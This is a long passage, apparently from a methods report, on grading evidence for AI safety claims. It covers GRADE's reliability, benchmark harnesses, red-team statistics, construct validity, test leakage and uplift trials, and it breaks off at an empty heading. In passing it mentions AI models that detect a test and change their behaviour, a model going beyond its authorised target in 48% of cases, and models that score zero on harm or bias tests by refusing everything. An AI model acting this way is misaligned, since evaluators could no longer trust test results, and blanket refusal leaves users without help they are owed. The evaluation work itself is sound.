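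Two later studies followed real reviews and their updates. In *The quality of evidence for medical interventions does not improve or worsen*, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2020) found that 68% of 151 updated Cochrane reviews kept the same rating for their main outcome. The rating fell in 28 reviews and rose in 20. Only 15 of the updated reviews had high-quality evidence. The study shows that high ratings are rare and that more research seldom changes a rating, but it cannot show whether the ratings were right, because it tracked ratings and not estimates.

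*High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) examined 207 pairs of original and updated reviews. The odds of a low or very low rating changing to moderate or high were 2.1 times the odds of a change in the opposite direction. Howick's team had found slightly more downward changes than upward ones, but it counted every change of level, while the 2.1 figure counts only changes between low or very low and moderate or high.

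The more awkward finding was that estimates of treatment effects shifted, on average, by the same small amount (a ratio of 1.02) whether the rating had risen or fallen. Djulbegovic and colleagues thought this showed an urgent need to refine how reviewers appraise evidence. Their conclusion may be too strong, since an average can hide errors in both directions. For reviews whose rating fell, the interval around that ratio ran from 0.44 to 2.37, which is too wide to rule out a large shift.

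The best evidence in GRADE's favour is *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024), which compared 150 Cochrane reviews of randomised trials with their updates. Of the 29 main outcomes that started with a high rating, 27 (93%) kept the same direction of effect and statistical significance. The shares for moderate, low and very low ratings were 76%, 65% and 75%. This suggests that findings rated high are more likely to hold up when a review is updated, but it doesn't show that findings rated moderate are more likely to hold up than those rated very low.

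This differs from Gartlehner's 71% to 76% for high ratings, but both samples are small, and the exact interval for 27 of 29 (about 77% to 99%) overlaps with the one for 12 of 17. The teams also defined stability differently, and Gartlehner's raters saw specially prepared extracts, while the 2024 study used ratings that review teams had published. The studies agree more closely on the lower grades, which in both were poor at distinguishing estimates that lasted from those that changed.

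Stability is also an imperfect proxy for truth. An updated meta-analysis usually includes the old trials, which limits how much the estimate changes. If the new trials share the flaws of the old ones, the estimate can remain stable but wrong. An imprecise result that was never statistically significant can also easily remain so, which may make evidence rated very low look more reliable than it is.

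### The starting level

GRADE starts randomised trials at a high rating and most other studies at a low one, and critics question whether this difference is justified. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, point out that a trial with very serious flaws ends up rated the same as a good observational study, and above laboratory research on how a treatment works. They see no reason why randomisation should make a study less vulnerable to poor execution. In a three-part series, Mercuri and Gafni traced GRADE through its successive versions and found neither a theory nor data to support its criteria. In their view, later changes did little to fix this. Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, goes further, arguing that medicine should abandon all rankings of evidence by type, including the most sophisticated.

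One reply to critics is that they read too much into the ranking. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, considers four possible meanings of the ranking and thinks that in GRADE it means something like "typically stronger". On that reading, a starting level is only a presumption, and the reasons for rating down or up are meant to correct it in particular cases. This seems a fair defence of the structure, but whether trials are typically stronger, and by how much, is a factual question that the 2024 stability study cannot answer, because it compared trials only with other trials.

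The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that a good trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it, and that further knowledge is needed to conclude that it will work elsewhere. GRADE's defenders can answer that the rating for indirectness covers this, but that answer is weaker in practice. Meader's reviewers could not agree on whether a trial's patients resembled the patients in question, and Hartling and colleagues left the matter out of their ratings because the published guidance conflicted on where it belonged.

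### Counting flaws and leaving out evidence

Reviewers lower the rating of a body of evidence by one level for most problems they find. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur give the example of a painkiller trial without proper blinding, which would drop from high to moderate. It would drop just as far if reviewers suspected reporting bias because industry had paid for the trial. GRADE gives no reason why such different problems should reduce confidence equally. The levels are also only ranks, so a step from high to moderate need not equal a step from moderate to low. The critics add that words like "serious" leave the rater to decide how much to deduct.

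In its guide to GRADE, BMJ Best Practice concedes that raters cannot apply the method mechanically and that two people may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same evidence. But the method makes the raters' reasons visible, so a reader who thinks poor blinding matters more than the raters did can say so.

The counting rule also has some support in data. In the 2024 study, Djulbegovic and colleagues found that the share of results that kept their direction and significance fell from 93% with no recorded limitation to 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. The number of limitations therefore predicted stability in the expected order, which the three lower grades did not. Perhaps reviewers lose detail when they reduce their reasons to a grade, which would be an argument for always printing the reasons.

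Reviewers may also count one weakness twice, as both inconsistency and imprecision, because scattered results tend to widen the interval around the average. *Simultaneous evaluation of the imprecision and inconsistency domains* (2024) describes an attempt to judge both at once using a prediction interval, roughly the range where the effect in a new setting would probably fall. The combined method agreed only moderately with the usual separate judgements.

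Mercuri and Baigrie (2018), in *What confidence should we have in GRADE?*, object that, as they read GRADE, reviewers who have trials tend to set aside laboratory and observational evidence. They compare GRADE with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability as evidence arrives, which counts weak evidence as well as strong. Suppose a guest wonders whether the host plays the piano. A grand piano in the sitting room is some evidence, and seeing the host perform at a concert is much better evidence, but a sensible guest uses both.

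Likelihood ratios show how much a rating can miss when it covers only trials. Suppose, using invented figures, that the trial results are ten times as probable if a drug works as if it does not, and that independent laboratory evidence is four times as probable. Someone who began at even odds should reach 10 to 1 (91%) after the trials and 40 to 1 (about 98%) after both. A reviewer who rates only the trials gives the same grade with or without the laboratory evidence.

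A single good trial can also earn a high rating. Mercuri and Baigrie imagine one with 2,000 participants that finds a 20% reduction in strokes, and they doubt that anyone should be very confident in it, because so many medical findings fail to replicate. Reviewers can lower the rating if the confidence interval crosses their threshold, but GRADE has no general deduction for a result that nobody has repeated. The Bayesian method requires someone to supply the probabilities, though, and experts may disagree about those as much as raters disagree about grades. Its advantage is that experts express their disagreement in numbers, which others can change.

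### Evidence from public health

These problems matter most where trials are scarce. Reviews of lifestyle and psychosocial programmes end with low or very low ratings even more often than reviews of drugs or surgery. *A Critical Review of Grading Systems*, by Irving, Eramudugolla and colleagues, lists eight concerns about grading instruments used in health policy, beginning with the lack of information about their validity and reliability.

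A pollutant that raises the risk of a disease from 1% to 1.2% in a city of ten million would cause 20,000 extra cases, but researchers could not randomly assign people to breathe it. Under GRADE, the evidence would start with a low rating, and it would not qualify for the increase allowed for large effects because the risk has not doubled. Even a hundred careful studies might not raise the rating. Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur say small effects like this are fairly common in medicine, and they worry that guideline panels will ignore them.

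The case for the low rating is that hidden differences between people can produce a 20% increase, as when smoking made coffee look like a cause of cancer. A panel can also act on low-certainty evidence when the stakes justify it. Both points are sound, but they do not explain why a careful study that follows people forward in time should start at the same level as a crude one. Hartling and colleagues thought it should not, and in their review of shoulder surgery they gave better grades to forward-looking studies that adjusted for differences between patients than to backward-looking studies that did not.

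### Core GRADE and automated rating

Meader and colleagues warned in 2014 that reviewers under time pressure could struggle to remember GRADE's guidance and apply it consistently. The *BMJ* series on Core GRADE has shorter instructions, which should ease that problem. It also requires a threshold, which should help with the precision judgements that Hartling's raters found difficult. The main agreement studies all predate the series, so they cannot show whether it has made ratings more consistent.

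Simplifying GRADE does not satisfy every critic. A letter to the *BMJ*, *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, argues that people use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed trials and that guidelines should demand better ones. Its main example is an American recommendation for breast cancer screening, although the letter concedes that GRADE was not formally used there. The danger is still real, because readers may take a formal grade as proof that someone has dealt with a trial's flaws.

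*AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, the Working Group's planned official software for rating the certainty of evidence about treatments. The developers used official guidance to write decision rules for each reason to change a rating, and GRADE experts validated the rules. A first version is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface before seeking the Working Group's formal approval. The team plans to keep humans in charge of the rating and add generative AI features later.

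An earlier system, described by Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) in *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, instead used neural networks trained on past ratings of 13,440 bodies of evidence from Cochrane reviews. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, was 0.5 for choosing among the four grades and 0.74 for separating high or moderate from low or very low. It detected deductions for risk of bias (0.78) and imprecision (0.75) fairly well, but scored only 0.3 to 0.4 on the other three reasons for deductions, largely because they were much rarer in the data. Newer models may do better, but any system trained on human ratings also learns from their inconsistencies.

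Written rules avoid that difficulty, since the same inputs always produce the same grade. But someone still has to use judgement to choose the threshold and to decide whether the patients in the trials are similar enough, and whoever writes the rules decides for every later user how much each flaw should count.

### What a field that copies GRADE would need

AI evaluators who adopt GRADE's four levels would also adopt its weaknesses. Indirectness is likely to cause the most trouble, because most of the evidence in a system card comes from tests that stand in for real use. Raters would constantly have to judge how directly the evidence applies, which is the kind of judgement Meader's reviewers agreed on least. It would help to replace that general question with narrower, checkable ones, such as whether the testers used the released version of the model and whether its filters were switched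 on.

They should also fix the threshold before they see the results, and have at least two trained people rate the evidence independently. Publishing both ratings would be more informative than publishing only the agreed one, especially since Mustafa's pairs were no more reliable after reaching a consensus. The rating itself need not take very long. Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes for experienced reviewers to rate one outcome, not counting the far longer work of collecting and summarising the studies.

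Starting levels are harder to transfer to AI evaluation. Medicine has decades of experience with trials and observational studies, yet some critics still find the gap between their starting levels unjustified. An AI evaluator who starts one kind of test at high and another at low should present this as a convention until someone has checked how often each kind turns out to be right. The lower grades also need careful wording, so that officials don't read "very low certainty" as "probably false". In the 2024 study, three-quarters of the results rated very low kept their direction and significance.

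Finally, someone would have to test the ratings against later events. Medical researchers can wait for new trials of the same drug, but AI companies often replace a model within months, before anyone has repeated the original tests. Evaluators could instead record a dated rating for each safety claim at release and compare it with what users, attackers and outside testers later find.

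## Benchmark scores and red-team results

A benchmark score is the share of tasks a model got right, and a red-team success rate is the share of attacks that worked. A person or a program marks the model's responses. The choices testers make before counting the results can change the score or success rate more than switching to a different model would.

### How testers produce a benchmark score

Testers run a benchmark through a harness, the software that passes each question to the model and collects its reply. The harness determines the instructions that come with the question, the tools the model can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. Testers also set the effort level (roughly, how much the model reasons before it answers) and the temperature, which controls how random the reply is. Results can vary between runs even when these settings stay the same, as Manheim notes in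 *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*.

Small changes in how a multiple-choice exam is set up can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Some developers also showed the model worked examples first or let it reason step by step, which raised its score, so two companies' results on the same exam were not always comparable. Newer models may be less sensitive to punctuation, but the setup still greatly affects their scores.

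Grading red-team replies takes judgement. A multiple-choice exam has an answer key, but a person or another language model has to decide whether a reply to a dangerous request is harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that a judge that flags borderline replies will report a higher harm rate for the same model than a more lenient one.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two setups

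*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a test of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player needs with a human baseline. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on one setup and 70.3% on another.

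The 70.3% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. There, the model can keep notes from move to move, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The 100% comes from an adapted harness, which preserves that reasoning and condenses the record of a long game instead of cutting off the oldest part. ARC Prize gave a fuller breakdown for the previous version of the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

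| Effort level of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the reasoning effort level made a difference of 45 percentage points, and the model did better with no effort than with a little. Effort hardly mattered with the adapted harness.

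The harness explains only part of the 99.9% score, although a critical article in The Next Web was headlined *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and the later 99.9% comes from a different set of games, but the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% is too large for the harness alone to explain.

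The main danger is comparing scores from different setups. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in a single column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted harness. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from about 8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The setup can even change which model is ahead. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 100% to 97.72% in the results table, but Faisal reports Fable ahead by 81.2% to 70.3% on the standard harness.

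Which score to use depends on the safety claim. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. The adapted settings are closer to those in OpenAI's own products, so they better indicate what users can get from the model. If the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, an official should want the strongest setup a determined user could assemble, because a weak setup makes the model look less able, and therefore safer, than it is.

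### How red teams produce a success rate

A red team's attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Kaur explains that this rate depends not only on the model but also on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way testers sample replies. If one team breaks a model in 5% of attempts and another team breaks a different model in 10%, the second team may simply have been more skilled. Kaur cites Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that testers rarely meet the conditions for comparing such rates between systems.

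Even the denominator can be unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. That number would have been more useful because users receive individual responses. Kaur looked at nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

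### The rule of three

Developers often report that a model did nothing harmful in a test. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. How much a 0% result shows depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of the next once you know p. The chance that a single trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sheet, set that chance to 5%:

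(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes every prompt in a test, the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. Statisticians call this the rule of three. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of about 3/520, or just under 0.6%. At that rate, a service that received 100,000 such requests a day could give more than 500 harmful answers a day.

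A test with no failures can be strong evidence that a model is better than its predecessor but weak evidence that it is safe. Ten clean trials would have been enough to show that GPT-6 Astra had improved, because a model that still failed 48% of the time would pass ten in a row only about once in 700 attempts. But ten clean trials are also compatible with a failure rate of 26% (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule of three is too rough for so few trials). Even 300 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 1%.

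### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to measure how much evidence a clean sheet provides. The calculation compares a worrying failure rate with an acceptable rate half as high. The ratio for n clean prompts is

[(1 − worrying rate)/(1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ

The worrying hypothesis is in the numerator, so a ratio below 1 favours safety, and a ratio close to 1 means the test provides very little evidence. The table gives the results for 520 prompts and the number of clean prompts needed to cut the odds of the worrying rate to a tenth of their value before the test.

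| Worrying and acceptable rates | Chance of a clean sheet at the worrying rate | Chance at the acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio | Clean prompts needed for a ratio of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 46,049 |

An official who considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely should, after seeing no failures in 520 prompts, assign only a 7% probability to the worrying rate of 1%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, because 520 prompts would probably produce no failures at either rate.

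These numbers depend on which failure rates are compared. If the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate is a model that never fails, the ratio is 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is somewhat stronger evidence but still weak. In the top row, a result with no failures was unlikely under both hypotheses, which suggests that the true rate is lower than either.

The evidence a regulator needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. It then needs a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as a practical limit for a benchmark, and that many clean prompts cannot halve the odds of a worrying rate below about 1 in 72,000. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons, for example, is that rare.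 If it is, a larger benchmark will not settle the question, and the regulator should ask for a different kind of evidence.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%.

### When trials are not independent

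All of these calculations assume independent trials, but benchmark trials often aren't independent. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2% instead of 0.6%. Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate, but clustering always makes a result with no failures less informative.

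Dependence between answers is more serious when a model detects the test and changes its behaviour, because that one change can affect every answer.

Red teams deliberately break the assumption that trials are independent. A skilled attacker learns from each reply, so a hundred connected attempts amount to one trial. A second trial requires a different person or a fresh random start. Applying the rule of three to Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 would give a meaningless upper limit of about 0.05%.

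A single campaign can still provide strong evidence if it is good at distinguishing weak safeguards from adequate ones. In Kaur's invented example, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide at the 0.1% rate. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because its scoring rule counted harmless text as a breach, a failure would have a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, which is weak evidence. The success rate against dangerous models is 90% in both cases, so a reader also needs the success rate against acceptable models.

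Testers can estimate the success rate against dangerous models with a positive control, a model they know has the weakness. Developers often build such models, but according to Kaur they almost never report how often the red team breaks them. Anthropic could have used one to estimate how often a team like Trajectory Labs would miss a serious weakness. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate, since testers first have to establish that a model is acceptable.

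### What one failure can settle

Suppose a company says that its model cannot produce working instructions for a certain attack. A thousand trials that produce no working instructions are compatible with that claim, but also with a model that produces them once in 10,000 attempts. A single set of working instructions disproves the claim. The remaining doubt is whether the finding is genuine, so another team should reproduce it on the released version of the model, and an expert should confirm that the instructions work. If the chance of a false finding is 1%, Kaur's likelihood ratio is 1/0.01, or 100, in favour of the model having the ability.

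One failure shows much less about how often failures happen. A model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts. If a model fails only once, the likelihood ratio for 1% against 0.5% is 0.15, so the single failure supports the lower rate. For 0.1% against 0.05%, one failure gives a ratio of 1.54, which is mild evidence for the higher rate. With 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the worrying one, no failures is stronger evidence than one failure whenever the worrying rate is above about 0.13%.

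Lawyers should check both the verb and the scope of a safety claim, because they determine what evidence can refute it. One confirmed failure refutes a claim that a model "cannot" do something, but assessing a claim that it "rarely does" requires the number of failures and the number of trials. Trajectory Labs' four successes with the help of a second model do not refute the claim that Fable 5.1 writes no complete exploits by itself, but they are strong evidence against a claim that it gives attackers no useful help.

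### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims and poorly founded policy. It calls for better reporting and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

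A model that refuses every question will pass any test that counts only harmful answers. Anthropic found the same weakness in a test of social bias, where 0 means no bias. Some of its models scored 0 without answering the questions, and its staff were pleased with the result until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

A safety test's name may also suggest more than its questions cover. Kaur examined eight test suites cited as evidence that a model is safe to release. One, XSTest, includes 250 safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses them. Another, SafetyBench, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A model could do well on both and still help an attacker.

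Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which means that people have solved every game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it leaves out players who gave up. ARC Prize also says a perfect score would not prove that a model has general intelligence, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

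The main worry about safety tests is that their prompts may not resemble real requests. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those users were not attackers, so the comparison cannot show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic and thinks building one should come before making benchmarks bigger.

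A model may also have learned to refuse familiar wordings without becoming more cautious about the underlying request. Testers can check this by rewording the prompts and trying kinds of attack that the developer has not seen.

### Leaked test questions

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include benchmark questions and their answers. A high score may then reflect memorization instead of ability. Manheim adds that even when the questions haven't leaked, developers often try to raise their scores on well-known tests, sometimes by training on similar questions.

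Test designers can keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the earlier ARC tests, explains that the organisers report top scores only on unpublished tasks, which include a "semi-private" set and a fully private one. But outsiders cannot check whether hidden questions are sensible or marked correctly. Because the MMLU exam was public, Anthropic was able to find questions in it that were mislabelled or impossible to answer.

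A gap between scores on public and hidden questions can be a sign of leakage, but the two sets may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, and those two scores alone are not enough to explain the gap.

Leaked test material can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on the test. If a model has memorised the answers to a virology exam, it will look more knowledgeable than it is. A low score is then stronger evidence that it lacks the knowledge, while a high score is weaker evidence of danger. If a model has memorised which prompts it should refuse, it will look safer than it is, which undermines the developer's claim that it is safe.

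### Rating down benchmark and red-team evidence

Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and supports this with a test in which the model complied with none of 520 public prompts. Under Core GRADE, a rater would start with the confidence interval, which runs from 0 to almost 0.6%. Because the interval crosses the claimed threshold of 0.1%, the rater can justify lowering the rating one level for imprecision. If the claim were "fewer than 1 in 100", the whole interval would lie below the threshold and the rating would not change. But if the prompts came in families of related prompts, the adjusted upper limit would be about 2%, and the interval would cross that threshold too.

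Indirectness will usually be the larger problem, and it will sometimes justify lowering the grade by two levels. The prompts may not resemble real attacks, or the testers may have used an earlier version of the model or a different set of filters. New attack methods can also make a sound result out of date, much as the omicron variants made the antibody trials out of date.

To assess risk of bias, a rater should look for anything that would push the result towards the developer's claim. In a test of dangerous abilities, that could be a weak harness or a low effort level. In a test of refusals, it could be a lenient judge or leaked prompts. A low score on a leaked virology exam would keep its level, because leaked questions tend to raise scores, which works against the developer's claim.

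Results from different setups often differ. If the harness explains the difference, as it does for ARC-AGI-3, the rater should give each setup its own estimate and rating instead of taking off a level for inconsistency. The rater should take off a level when two red teams with similar skill, time and access reach different results and nobody can explain why.

Reporting bias is hard to rule out because a developer can run a test many times, under many settings, and publish the most favourable result. Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, sampling method and decision criteria before testing. If a developer has not done this and does not list all the tests it ran, a rater has good grounds to record reporting bias as "strongly suspected" and lower the rating by one level.

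## Randomised trials of people using AI

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help. It therefore tests the claim that a model "does not materially help a novice attacker" more directly than benchmarks and red teaming, which mostly examine the model's output. The organisers recruit people, randomly assign some of them to have access to an AI system, and compare what the two groups achieve. The group without AI normally keeps its internet access, because the trial is meant to measure what the model adds to the tools people already have.

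### Why chance decides who gets the AI

People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or have easier work than people who don't, and either difference could explain why they do better. When a trial assigns AI use at random, such differences tend to even out, and the confidence interval shows how large a gap chance alone might leave. Because random assignment removes most rival explanations, GRADE would start an uplift trial at high certainty.

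Problems can still arise after participants are assigned to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several that are typical of AI: people in the comparison group may use a chatbot anyway, colleagues in different groups may influence one another, and the developer may update the model during the trial. According to the guidelines, a single trial is evidence about one combination of model, task and user, not about AI in general.

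### Experienced software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers, who had worked on the large open-source projects involved for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Each programmer did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, so differences in skill between programmers mattered less than if half the group had gone without AI throughout.

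Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. The programmers' mistaken estimates are a good reason to be careful with studies that ask participants how much AI helped, such as Anthropic's crop disease exercise, in which every team had the model.

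The trial also shows that chance can leave the groups unequal. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the programmers made before the coin flips. The 19% figure comes from an analysis that adjusts for this.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers these data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

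The main problem was that programmers had come to dislike working without AI. Some therefore declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

When programmers hold back tasks from the trial, the comparison between the submitted tasks is still fair, but it leaves out the work on which AI would have helped most. Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem because they undo the random assignment. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was.

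Nobody knows how much the selection lowered the measured speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data under assumptions chosen to favour large effects and estimates a speedup of about 20%. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

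### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for work that could be misused. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

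The organisers took unusual care to limit bias. They registered the main outcome in advance, an independent statistician ran the random assignment, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). On one basic task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the organisers tracked.

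Other studies have found much larger effects on different outcomes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written and computer-based problems and found that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan. A rater should not treat these results as contradicting Active Site's, because answering questions and writing a plan are different from carrying out the work.

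### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main outcome. This result would be unsurprising if AI made no difference, and fairly unsurprising if it helped quite a lot. If 66 in every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, the interval ranges from about 16 to about 170 succeeding with AI.

Likelihood ratios show which effects the trial is evidence against. Nine people succeeded, and the two groups were almost the same size. If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled the chance of success, we would expect about six of the nine successes to come from the AI group. Four did. The table gives the approximate probability of that split for several possible effects.

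| True effect of AI on the chance of success | Expected share of successes from the AI group | Probability that 4 of 9 come from it | Likelihood ratio compared with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 24.6% | 1 |
| Doubles it | 2/3 | 10.2% | 0.42 |
| Triples it | 3/4 | 3.9% | 0.16 |
| Multiplies it by five | 5/6 | 0.8% | 0.03 |

An official who initially thought no effect and a doubling equally likely should still give the doubling a probability of about 29%. If the official had instead thought no effect and a fivefold effect equally likely, the probability of the fivefold effect should fall from 50% to about 3%. The second result is useful because forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

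The trial had limited power to detect an effect because so few participants succeeded. When the organisers chose the sample size, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence. This result suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. But the team turned to this analysis only after the planned one had proved weak, and an average across tasks doesn't show how many people could complete the whole sequence.

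Whether the trial supports a claim of "no material uplift" depends on what counts as material. The whole interval for the main outcome lies below a threshold of tripling but crosses a threshold of doubling. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that controlled trials are hard to interpret unless the organisers specify the threshold beforehand. In their study at Amazon, non-experts wrote plans that specialists graded, and the team confirmed material uplift in only one of the four CBRN domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Without fixed criteria, a company could define "material" after seeing the four results.

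### Rating the trials down

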